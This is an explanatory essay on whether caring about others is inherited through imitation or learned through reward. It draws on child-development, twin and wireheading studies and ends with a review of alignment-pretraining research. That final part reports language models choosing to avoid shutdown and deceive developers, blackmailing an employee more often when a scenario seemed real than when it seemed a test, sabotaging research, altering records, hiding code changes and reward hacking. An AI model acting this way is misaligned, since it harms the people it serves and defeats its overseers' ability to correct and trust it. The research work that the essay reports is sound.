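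Such a belief could grow into a concern. Each time the child strokes the jar with the feather and gets the toy, temporal difference learning raises the value of the stroking, just as the rat's kitchen gained value by coming before the food. The child never finds out that the feather is unnecessary, because it never tries without it. It may come to like the ritual itself, as the agent in the maze kept collecting keys it no longer needed. A custom such as washing before a meal or laying flowers on a grave might come to matter to a child this way. The child would learn the custom from other people, and its own rewards would give the custom value. Overimitation experiments usually last minutes, so they cannot show how often this happens.

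### When sharing begins to differ

A child gives up very little by adopting a custom about boxes. Giving away food is a greater sacrifice, and it comes closer to what people mean by caring about someone. In 2013, Bailey House and colleagues reported how this kind of generosity develops in six societies, including city dwellers in Los Angeles, villagers in Fiji, Aka foragers in central Africa and Himba herders in Namibia. They tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults.

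In one task, the participant could take two pieces of food and leave another person with none, or take one piece so that both had one. In another task, the participant got one piece either way and only decided whether the other person got one too.

When sharing meant giving up food, young children in all six societies behaved much alike and became less generous as they approached middle childhood. From then on, they behaved more like the adults around them, so they shared more in some societies than in others. When children could share without giving up food, they became steadily more generous with age, with little difference between societies.

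Children overimitate from their second year. If they learned generosity the same way, we might expect societies to differ in how willing children are to give up something for others long before middle childhood, unless small children seldom see adults face such choices. A further study of eight societies, published by House and colleagues in 2020, suggests another explanation. In middle childhood, children became more willing to follow a rule that the researchers had just given them, at around the age when societies began to differ in this kind of generosity. Children of that age may be learning what people expect of them and coming to care about meeting those expectations.

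This is good evidence that culture affects how much children will give up for others, but weaker evidence about why they do it. A ten-year-old who shares might want the other child to have food, want to be fair, or want a good reputation. When children could share without giving anything up, their choices varied little between societies. Perhaps children everywhere come to prefer that others have enough when they lose nothing by it, because of their makeup or common experience, and their society influences how much they will give up for it.

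In a 1975 experiment, J. Philippe Rushton had children aged 7 to 11 watch an adult win tokens in a game and either give some to charity or keep them all. The children who had seen the generous adult gave more of their own winnings, both then and two months later. It is hard to tell from this whether they had come to care more about the charity or had learned what people do with tokens.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, argues that caregivers pass on the goals and values of earlier generations while giving children the safety to invent new ones. She offers this as an observation about human life and doesn't claim to know the mechanism. Children regularly reject their parents' values, which they could never do if they only copied, so her account adds something that imitation leaves out.

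### Twins and the family home

Byrnes accepts that culture matters but doubts that parents have much lasting influence on what kind of adults their children become. He relies on studies of twins and adopted children. Identical twins are genetically about twice as alike as fraternal twins, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. If r_I is how closely identical twins resemble each other on some trait, and r_F is the same figure for fraternal twins, then a simple estimate of the contributions to differences between people is

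genes = 2(r_I − r_F)

shared upbringing = 2r_F − r_I

Adult personality correlates at roughly 0.5 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins, which implies that genes account for about half of the variation and shared upbringing for little or none. The rest comes from measurement error and from everything that makes siblings in the same home different. Adopted children also grow up to resemble their adoptive parents very little in personality. Both results would be surprising if children acquired their characters by imitating their parents.

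Helpfulness follows the same pattern, but not at first. In 2006, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin analysed how the parents of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins rated their children's kindness and helpfulness. At age two, shared upbringing accounted for 47 percent of the differences between children and genes for 32 percent. By seven, shared upbringing had fallen to 3 percent and genes had risen to 61 percent. The home seems to have a large effect on how helpful toddlers are, as the research on encouragement also suggests, and much less effect by about the age when House and colleagues found societies beginning to diverge.

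These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Twin studies explain why people within a population differ from one another, but they don't measure influences that reach every family in it. Suppose children share their food 20 percent of the time on average in one town and 70 percent in another. Within each town, children vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, entirely because of their genes. Twin researchers working in either town will find that upbringing contributes nothing to the differences between children. Yet a baby who moves from the first town to the second will grow up to share 50 percentage points more often than if it had stayed. If the researchers combined equal numbers of twins from both towns, they would attribute 86 percent of the variation to shared upbringing.

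Most twin studies have compared families in one country, and often quite similar families. They are therefore strong evidence against the idea that ordinary differences between parents shape adult personality, but weak evidence about the influence of culture as a whole. They also measure traits, such as agreeableness, more often than what people care about. Upbringing obviously affects which language people speak, and twin researchers find that it strongly affects which religion they belong to. Two equally devout people may have inherited similar temperaments but follow different religions because of how they were raised.

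So the commenter's "parents and peers" may overstate the influence of parents and understate that of everyone else. Byrnes's account predicts something similar, because a child who wants to fit in will attend to the people whose opinions matter to it, and by the age of ten those are often other children. Imitation alone doesn't explain the shift towards other children, because a child who simply copied what it saw most should keep resembling the people it lives with.

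### Kindness as the only thing a child has seen

One reader of Byrnes suggested that children might absorb kindness without any motive, as a default assumption that reward had no part in creating. The reader compared this to object permanence, believing that infants learn it because everyone around them treats objects as permanent and they never consider the alternative. Such kindness might be more robust than Byrnes expects, since it wouldn't depend on continued reward.

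Byrnes doubted the comparison. He couldn't see what evidence there could be that culture teaches object permanence, since nobody has raised children among adults who think that objects vanish. Newly hatched chicks also have it without a culture. His main answer was that there is no society on Earth where people are kind and honest because it has never occurred to any of them to be otherwise. People know they could lie or be cruel, so when they don't, they are choosing according to what they want overall.

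The reader accepted the general point but wondered whether all cooperation is really a choice, and whether early imitation might still shape a child's later social drives. The first doubt has some merit, because people don't consider every option open to them. A customer who walks past an unattended handbag in a café usually hasn't decided against stealing it, because the thought never came up. The habits and expectations a child picks up from others probably determine which options come to mind, and in that sense much everyday decency may be a default rather than a choice.

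But this default lasts only until the child sees an alternative. Well before they start school, children see others grab toys, tell lies and get away with it. A child who had been kind only for lack of other ideas would now know of another option and have no reason to reject it. If the child still doesn't want to take the toy, they must have some preference, such as a dislike of seeing the other child cry or a wish to be someone who doesn't do that. Byrnes makes a similar point about watching in general: seeing water go over a cliff doesn't make anyone want to jump off it. An observer can learn from other people that kindness is possible, how to be kind and what kindness leads to, and can use that knowledge to manipulate them.

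## People offered a feeling in place of the fact

Adults, unlike animals and toddlers, can say whether they would accept a feeling in place of the thing that usually causes it, and both Byrnes and the commenter appealed to what adults seem to prefer. The commenter imagined offering a mathematician a drug that would make them feel they had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician would probably refuse. Since people aren't magical, the commenter reasoned, some combination of ordinary learning methods must be able to produce an agent that turns down this kind of reward hacking.

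### The mathematician's pill

Byrnes answered that nobody is born wanting to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He guessed that people come to want this because a proof would satisfy two innate drives: curiosity, which makes it rewarding to clear up confusion, and the drive to feel liked or admired.

| Offer | Answer Byrnes expects | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An intense experience of working out something important and enjoying people's admiration, but no proof of the hypothesis | Yes | Both drives get what they want, presumably from some other theorem |
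| A false memory of having proved it | No | Neither drive gets anything |
| The same good feeling, without insight or admiration | No | It sounds like cocaine, which the person has never tried and doesn't want |
| The real proof, passed on in secret, with full public credit | Yes from some people | The admiration is real, but some people don't enjoy admiration they haven't earned |

The first offer does not address the commenter's question, because the mathematician assumes that a real discovery will follow. Someone who understood that the pill would produce the experience of discovery without any theorem might well refuse it.

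Byrnes's explanation of the false memory also seems incomplete. On his theory, a thought can trigger approval reward, so a person who wrongly remembered proving the hypothesis would feel proud whenever it came to mind. A mathematician who chose by forecasting future reward would then have reason to take the pill. The mathematician more likely refuses because they know, while deciding, that taking the pill won't produce a proof. They judge the plan by their present values, as the agent with the button does when it rejects the wire.

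Byrnes comes close to the inheritance view in the case of the borrowed proof. He attributes the refusals to non-behaviourist reward, which would mean that people's innate makeup supplies their preference for the real thing. He doesn't need that kind of reward to explain why people refuse bare pleasure, since an option they haven't tried can keep a low learned value.

None of these offers isolates a concern for mathematics. A closer match to the rabbit case would be a dying mathematician who chooses whether a stranger's proof is published or burned, then immediately forgets the choice. Neither choice would bring a later reward through curiosity or admiration. A mathematician who still wanted the proof published would care about what happens to it, though a lifetime of rewarding work could have taught them to care.

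### A secret kept under torture

Another participant in the thread described a captured Communist revolutionary who lets his captors torture him to death rather than reveal a secret. The participant compared talking to reward hacking, because it would stop the pain. They suggested that evolution built part of human motivation to work like a utility function over states of the world or whole histories, and that people learn what this function values through social pressure, other rewards and reasoning. Once learned, these values sometimes resist further change. The participant also suspected that evolution had complicated the brain's wiring and learning rules to prevent the most harmful kinds of reward hacking, and expected the result to be a mishmash of partial solutions.

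Byrnes gave a simpler explanation. Pain counts against staying silent, the drive to feel admired counts in favour, and the prisoner chooses whichever option seems more motivating. Social rewards are also rewards, so a reward learner need not betray the secret. He knew of no case in which evolution had fine-tuned the brain's architecture or learning rules to prevent reward hacking, and he thought changes to the reward function would have been enough in ancestral conditions.

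Suppose loyalty adds 10 to the appeal of silence and the pain subtracts 6. The prisoner stays silent, but he talks if the pain grows to 12. If he expects to die, the textbook sum of future rewards would not produce his silence, because nobody's admiration can reward him after death. The 10 has to come from how the plan looks to him now. Batson and Shaw (1991) raise the similar possibility that people who gave up their places in a rescue craft wanted to escape guilt and shame, or hoped for praise or a reward in an afterlife.

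The two readings predict different behavior if the prisoner stops expecting his comrades' approval. Suppose his captors convince him that his comrades have abandoned the cause and would think better of him for talking. If his goal is locked in, he should stay silent. On Byrnes's account, silence would lose some of its appeal, although he might still imagine a dead hero's approval, and old values can take time to fade. Stories of prisoners who held out rarely include a case like this.

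The participant then asked why people don't form a group and admire one another all day. Byrnes replied that groups of friends do this to some extent. But he thinks admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone whose reaction seems to matter, so that meeting them is exciting or slightly tense. A friend who approves of everything you do becomes less rewarding, and you look for someone harder to impress. People also conflict over who leads. If one child wants to talk about trains and the other about dinosaurs, they can't both have an attentive listener. If this is right, the human reward function itself keeps mutual admiration from being an easy source of reward.

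### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a larger version of the mathematician's offer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A machine would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. You could program a lifetime of such experiences in advance. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers took this as strong evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a person's life go better for them.

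Most people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) found that 66 of 79 students, or about 84 percent, preferred reality. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned people who depended on them, although Nozick had said that everyone else could plug in too.

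In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along, and to say whether they wanted to leave. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, and 46 percent of that group chose to stay. He told another third that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 87 percent stayed. He told the rest that they were really millionaires in Monaco, and 50 percent stayed. In another version, he stressed that real life would be unlike anything they had known, and 59 percent stayed. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real.

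This attachment probably explains only part of the refusal. If people wanted only to keep their familiar lives, about 84 percent should have stayed in the machine when they knew nothing about the alternative. Only 46 percent did, and the other 54 percent chose reality. If familiarity affects choices equally in both directions, its effect is half the difference between 84 and 54, or 15 percentage points, and about 69 percent would choose reality without it. This estimate is rough because De Brigard's groups had about 24 people each, which gives a margin of error of around 20 points. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a figure of 13 percent choosing reality, but that comes from the prison version, where people had an obvious reason to stay.

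Weijers tried to remove the effect of familiarity by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. About 55 percent of participants thought Boris would do best to spend the rest of his life there. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and 73 of 81 participants chose reality.

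Rowland's version is the closest of these surveys to the test for caring about the world, because Boris will feel equally good either way and won't remember choosing. But participants judged what was best for Boris rather than choosing for themselves. They also couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 indicated in a written explanation that they would have preferred that answer. And because the two lives are equally pleasant, even a very slight preference for reality would be enough to decide the answer. Together, the two surveys suggest that many people value contact with reality but would give it up for enough pleasure. This fits Byrnes's claim that most people have a weak wireheading drive, which competes with everything else they want.

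In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 percent of participants accepted the machine, but 53 percent accepted a pill that would give them similarly pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill is a different choice, because someone who takes it still sees the real world and lives among real people, though their feelings no longer fit their situation. Given that difference, many people who would not give up the real world for pleasure seem willing to accept pleasure that lets them stay in it.

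The result is also a problem for Byrnes's prediction that the mathematician would refuse bare pleasure. About half of the participants were willing to take a harmless pill that offered something like it. People may refuse cocaine mainly because they have learned to associate it with harms such as addiction, prison and ruined careers, not because they object to pleasure without a cause. This explanation would still fit Byrnes's general account, in which learned associations determine how attractive a plan seems.

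### Taking the shocks for Elaine

Unlike answering a survey, helping in the psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments required a sacrifice. He wanted to know whether empathic people help in order to relieve the other person's suffering or their own distress. As In-Mind's *Altruism* explains, someone who only wants to relieve their own distress should leave if that is easier than helping. Someone who wants the other person's suffering to stop should help anyway, because leaving wouldn't end it.

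Batson and his colleagues used this reasoning in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). In the first experiment, 44 female students watched what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. The video was a recording, and Elaine was an actor. She said a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked whether the participant would take her place.

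Some participants had seen a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests closely matched their own, which tends to increase empathy. Others had seen one in which her values and interests were very different from theirs. If they refused to help, half of each group could leave and the other half would have to watch eight more trials. Each of the four resulting groups had 11 participants.

| Empathy for Elaine | Helped when they could leave | Helped when they had to keep watching |
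|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 11 (18 percent) | 7 of 11 (64 percent) |
| High | 10 of 11 (91 percent) | 9 of 11 (82 percent) |

Women with little empathy mostly left if they could, while nearly all of those with more empathy stayed to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, further experiments with other kinds of need and other ways to escape showed the same pattern. The pattern did not hold when the researchers described the shocks as clearly painful. Then even empathic participants tended to leave when they could, so they would suffer only so much for Elaine, and the revolutionary's loyalty may have a similar limit.

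The main objection is that leaving the room doesn't stop a person from thinking about Elaine. Empathic participants may have expected the memory to trouble them, in which case helping was their only escape. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could stop thinking about the other person. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected stopping to be fairly easy.

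This experiment is a practical counterpart to the case of the rabbit and the amnesia pill. A person who helps only to avoid future distress should stop helping if they expect to forget, so the result counts against that motive. But as in the rabbit case, participants may still have been avoiding discomfort they felt while choosing, in this case at the thought of leaving Elaine. Byrnes would say that concern consists of this kind of discomfort about what happens to another person.

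In 1987, Robert Cialdini and colleagues gave people a placebo and said it would temporarily keep their mood from changing, so helping could not cheer them up. Empathic participants then helped less, which suggests that their motive had been to improve their own mood. But in 1989, Batson and colleagues offered participants another way to feel better, telling them to expect an experience that would soon lift their mood anyway, and the empathic ones still helped. In an earlier experiment by Batson's group, empathic participants also felt better once the other person's need was gone, whether or not they had helped. Hepach and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they measured toddlers' pupils.

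People could still have helped to win admiration. To test this, Batson's group had students read notes from Janet, a lonely newcomer who hoped to find a friend. Students asked to imagine her feelings offered to spend more time with her, even when they believed nobody would find out if they refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such secrecy wouldn't hide the choice from God, and that people may also help because they want to follow a norm. In 2018, McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed with 680 participants that empathy leads to more helping, but this doesn't show which motive lies behind it.

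### A lever connected to the brain

Experiments on laboratory animals have come much closer to wireheading than any survey can. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that delivered a short burst of current with each press. Rats with electrodes in certain regions pressed repeatedly, one of them more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. When the researchers switched the current off, the rats soon stopped. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation and starved.

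There are a few human cases. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a young man's brain in a notorious attempt to change his homosexuality. The man pressed the button that stimulated his brain about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested when the researchers took it away. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose electrode, implanted to control chronic pain, also caused erotic sensations. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to make it stronger. Several times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

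These cases support the view that a person can become trapped by a direct source of reward once they have tried it. They don't show that understanding the source is enough to trap someone, because the rats didn't know what the lever did until they felt the current, and the woman had accepted her electrode as a treatment for pain. But she had a family and, presumably, the ordinary inherited attachments to real people, and these didn't protect her. So any protection that evolution provides must be too weak, at least in some people, to resist a strong enough current.

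Her pleas for help also show that the device didn't take over all her values at once. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed, but would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A person can want to protect some desires from their own reward system and fail to do so.

### Wanting something without liking it

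The woman's stimulation later came with attacks of anxiety, so pleasure alone doesn't explain her behaviour well. Robinson and Berridge, who ran the salt-lever experiment, distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the pull towards getting it. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly different brain systems.

Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant regions will starve next to food unless someone feeds them. But they still lick their lips as healthy rats do when sugar touches their tongues. They like the sugar but don't want it. The reverse can also happen. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated an area of the hypothalamus that made rats eat eagerly, but their facial reactions gave no sign that the food tasted better. Robinson and Berridge think drugs can make the wanting system increasingly sensitive, which would explain why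 people with addictions sometimes crave a drug they barely enjoy.

The surveys are less directly relevant to the dispute because the experience machine offers pleasant feelings, whereas wireheading gives the learner a reward signal. Byrnes says that pleasure has a complicated relationship with the brain's reward signal. Someone who refuses a life of pleasure has not necessarily refused reward in the technical sense, and a signal that trained them to keep coming back might not feel especially pleasant. The cases of the rats and patients are closer to what the commenter feared, but they are much rarer.

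Most people who try an addictive drug do not end up like Portenoy's patient. In 1994, James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler estimated from a large American survey what share of people who had ever used a drug had at some point been dependent on it. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated from a later survey what share of users would ever become dependent.

| Drug | Had become dependent (1994) | Expected to become dependent eventually (2011) |
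|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 32 percent | 68 percent |
| Heroin | 23 percent | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17 percent | 21 percent |
| Alcohol | 15 percent | 23 percent |
| Cannabis | 9 percent | 9 percent |

Household surveys miss many people who are homeless, in prison or dead, so the heroin figure in particular may be too low. People who choose to try a drug may also differ from those who refuse it. Nicotine comes first although its high is fairly mild, which fits the distinction between wanting and liking. Smoking also gives the brain many chances to learn, since someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, at ten puffs each, takes about 73,000 puffs a year.

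In the simple model of the button and the wire, a single trial of a much stronger reward was enough to make the agent keep choosing it. Few drug users respond that way. Drugs have drawbacks, such as hangovers, expense and other people's disapproval, and they compete with rewards that users already value. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats that had learned to give themselves methamphetamine or heroin nearly always chose a minute with another rat over the drug. The rats chose the drug more often if the researchers delayed the social reward or punished them for choosing it.

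People can also recover from addiction. Lee Robins studied American soldiers returning from Vietnam in the early 1970s. About a fifth had been addicted to narcotics there, but only about 5 percent of those men became addicted again in their first year home. Byrnes's claim that wireheading is an attractor therefore holds less strongly for drugs than for current delivered directly to the brain.

### Opposite conclusions from refusing cocaine

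Byrnes said he thinks of himself as pretty smart but doesn't want highly addictive drugs. The commenter agreed about the refusal but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Their disagreement comes down to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. People's wants come from reward learning within their own lives.
2. Reward learners come to want the reward itself once they understand where it comes from.
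3. Many people understand what cocaine does and don't want it.

The commenter accepts the second and third claims, and concludes that reward learning within a lifetime cannot be the full explanation and that evolution must have given people their attachment to reality. Byrnes accepts the first and third, and concludes that reward learning does not make an agent want the reward. Both arguments are logically valid. Both sides expect people to refuse cocaine, so more examples of people refusing it cannot favour either argument.

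If people refuse a drug because of an innate attachment to reality, even those who know nothing bad about it should be somewhat reluctant to take it. If they refuse because of learned associations, people who haven't learned them should have little objection. The history of cocaine supports the second explanation. In the late nineteenth century, doctors recommended cocaine, manufacturers put it in wines and tonics, and large numbers of people took it willingly. But few of them thought of it as a shortcut around reality, and their ancestors had never encountered purified cocaine, so it might not have triggered an inherited protection.

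A more decisive observation would have to come from an artificial learner, because it would have no evolved makeup. It would need to plan ahead, continue learning, understand its own reward channel and be able to reach it easily, but never have used it. If agents like this usually left the channel alone without any special protection, the second claim would be false and the commenter's argument would fail. If they usually took control of it as soon as they understood it, Byrnes would have to explain why people are different. Agents that were too simple to understand the channel, or that triggered it by accident, would not be evidence either way.

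Even the first result would show only that reward learning could have produced a person who refuses cocaine. Evolution might still have supplied human concern by another route, such as the one Sober and Wilson described for parents.

### Wanting the machine after all

The participant who had mentioned the revolutionary also questioned whether people would keep refusing pleasure. They thought people might plausibly choose wireheading after enough reflection, either literally or in a virtual world with artificial friends. They saw two reasons to hold off for now, though both could eventually disappear. People are uncertain about their values and may yet find a good reason to stay with reality. Someone who wireheads early also gives up the better, longer version they could have had by waiting for more resources and security.

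Byrnes said that a future without feelings of friendship, compassion and connection would seem bad to him and almost everyone else, and that he doubted reflection would change his mind. But the virtual world could contain all of those feelings, so to reject it he would have to care whether his friends there actually existed.

Professional philosophers have had more practice than most people at thinking about the question. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 77 percent of them said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13 percent said they would. But Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the scenario, and many of them had learned as students that refusing was the right answer.

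If longer reflection led people to enter the machine, their present concern for the world would still be real. A parent who would someday reason their way out of loving a child loves the child now. The change would show that the concern was not stable under reflection, however the person had acquired it. People could be argued out of an inherited concern as easily as a learned one, unless evolution had also made it resistant to argument.

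## Language models and what human text passes on

Children seem to need a motive before they copy anything that takes effort, but a language model in pretraining copies human text with no innate drives and no reward. If it comes to care about anything at this stage, it must have got that concern from what people wrote. Pretraining is therefore the clearest artificial case of the inheritance by imitation that the commenter had in mind.

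### From prediction to behaviour

A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The training algorithm then checks which token the writer actually used and calculates a loss:

loss = −log P(actual next token | text so far)

Suppose a story reads "The child was crying, so she", and the next word is "knelt". If the model gave "knelt" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.7. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make "knelt" a little more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write text of its own. It picks a token using the same probabilities with which it predicts human writing, adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

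Learning from the pretraining loss differs from learning from reward. In pretraining, the model is shown the right answer after every guess, and its guesses have no effect on what it reads next. An agent learning from reward finds out only how well its own attempt went, and has to try something else to learn whether that would have been better.

Byrnes thinks brains lack this route because predicting what someone will do is different from sending commands to one's own muscles. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he uses partly made-up numbers for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. A random network has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 percent, training on ratings from people or AI to 1 percent, and reward training on problems with checkable answers to 30 percent. Byrnes attributes 99 percent of the improvement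 to pretraining. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 gained, or 95 percent, which still supports his point that later training mostly selects among behaviours the model already has. He adds that models acquire human-like desires and beliefs along with the behaviour, because these underlie it.

### A concern or a character

People also write about cruelty and fraud, and a language model has to predict a murderer's letter as well as a nurse's, so pretraining can't simply pass on kindness. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the persona selection model, a proposal by Marks and colleagues that a language model learns many characters during pretraining and that later training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant.

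On this view, the chance of a kind act depends on which character the text so far suggests:

P(kind act | text) = sum over characters of P(character | text) × P(kind act | character)

Suppose a language model can play only two characters, a caring one who acts kindly 95 percent of the time and a ruthless one who does so 10 percent of the time. If the text makes the caring character 90 percent likely, the model acts kindly about 87 percent of the time. If the text reads like a thriller and makes the caring character only 40 percent likely, the model acts kindly 44 percent of the time.

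This allows two readings of a model's good behaviour. Someone who thinks the model has acquired a concern can argue that, to predict what a caring person would do in thousands of new situations, it must work out what would happen to others and let that determine the choice. Caring about the world, as defined here, means choosing that way. Someone who thinks the model has learned only to portray concern can answer that it would continue the ruthless character just as readily, so what happens to others affects its choice only while the text requires a character who cares.

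If the concern is more than a part the model plays, it should persist when the model is given a different name, when it writes in a different genre, when acting on the concern means giving something up, and when nobody seems to be watching. Failing these tests would be evidence that the model is only playing a part, but passing them would not be conclusive, because a model that played a caring person well would also be kind in private.

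### Stories about well-behaved machines

In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), Geodesic Research tested whether what people write about AI affects how a model behaves in the role of an AI. The researchers trained small models, with 6.9 billion weights each, on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a shorter stage called midtraining. They trained one model on the ordinary mixture and another on the same mixture with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary mixture plus about 1 percent invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

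The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. One action was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

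| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary mixture | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Almost nothing | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9 percent | 6 percent |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51 percent is not evidence that the bad stories made the model more likely to misbehave. The good stories had a much clearer effect, which extended to the textbook questions. The model trained on almost nothing about AI also did better than the one trained on the ordinary mixture, perhaps because it had to rely on what it had learned about people.

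Tice and colleagues then trained all four models on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with the good stories chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary one. Models given the stories only in an extra final 1 percent of pretraining behaved nearly as well as those given them throughout. But the model pretrained with the bad stories also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, so exposure to misbehaviour in pretraining may have made it easier for the later training to remove.

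The models in this experiment only said what they would do, and none went through reinforcement learning. They may also have learned an expectation about how AIs behave rather than a value. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar finding by Chen and colleagues, in which documents that described language models as frequent reward hackers made models hack more.

### The same stories in a stronger model

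In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, reported a test of Geodesic's documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three were then trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, without any safety training.

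On Geodesic's own questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good stories and the one trained on bad stories scored about the same on all but two tests, and the latter did better on one of those two. Both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the model had to act rather than talk, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

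These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model absorbed the values of the AIs it read about. Korbak and colleagues suggest that both sets of documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, however the AIs in them behaved. They also warn that such documents might make a model better at recognising tests rather than better behaved.

### Blackmail by another name

Different text had a stronger effect at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes the character it wants Claude to have. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated documents about this constitution and fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. The stories described the characters' reasons and inner lives as well as their actions.

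One of their tests puts the model in charge of a company's email. The model learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Training on the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reward training for harmlessness. Geodesic points out that this reward training did not push against the model's good behaviour, and that the report lacks the detail needed to repeat the work.

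Explaining ethical reasons seems to improve a model's behaviour more than giving examples alone. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant turned down an unethical shortcut, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3 percent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users on the users' own dilemmas. A model that had only memorised scenes would not have benefited so much from advice about other people's problems, so this is some of the best evidence that text can pass on something general.

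But the good behaviour also depended on which character the model was playing. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what they believed than when asked what Claude believed. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a situation is unlike its safety training, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and does what an AI in such a story would do. More recently, Anthropic has described further failures in new simulated workplaces, where AI agents altered records or hid changes to code.

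The blackmail scenario also provides evidence about unobserved behaviour. In Anthropic's original 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 6.5 percent of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and in 55.1 percent of those where it wrote that the situation was real. Two-year-olds helped an adult whose back was turned, but this model behaved much worse when it seemed to think the stakes were real. The runs were grouped by what the model wrote rather than at random, so whatever made it suspect a test may also have made blackmail less appealing. The model had also been through reward training, so its behaviour can't be attributed to human text alone.

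### The charter and the cheapest crew

If a model has inherited a concern from text, the concern should withstand a little contrary evidence. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with an invented job, dispatching crews on trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter that gives work to the qualified crews who have had the least. They trained others on the same amount of text about dispatchers who always hire the cheapest crew. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters.

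The researchers then trained each model on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew, so either motive could explain the choice. When the researchers later made the two conflict, models that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and models that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

Next, Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter models followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit models chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time. In CoinRun, too, misplacing the coin in just 2 percent of levels changed what the agents pursued.

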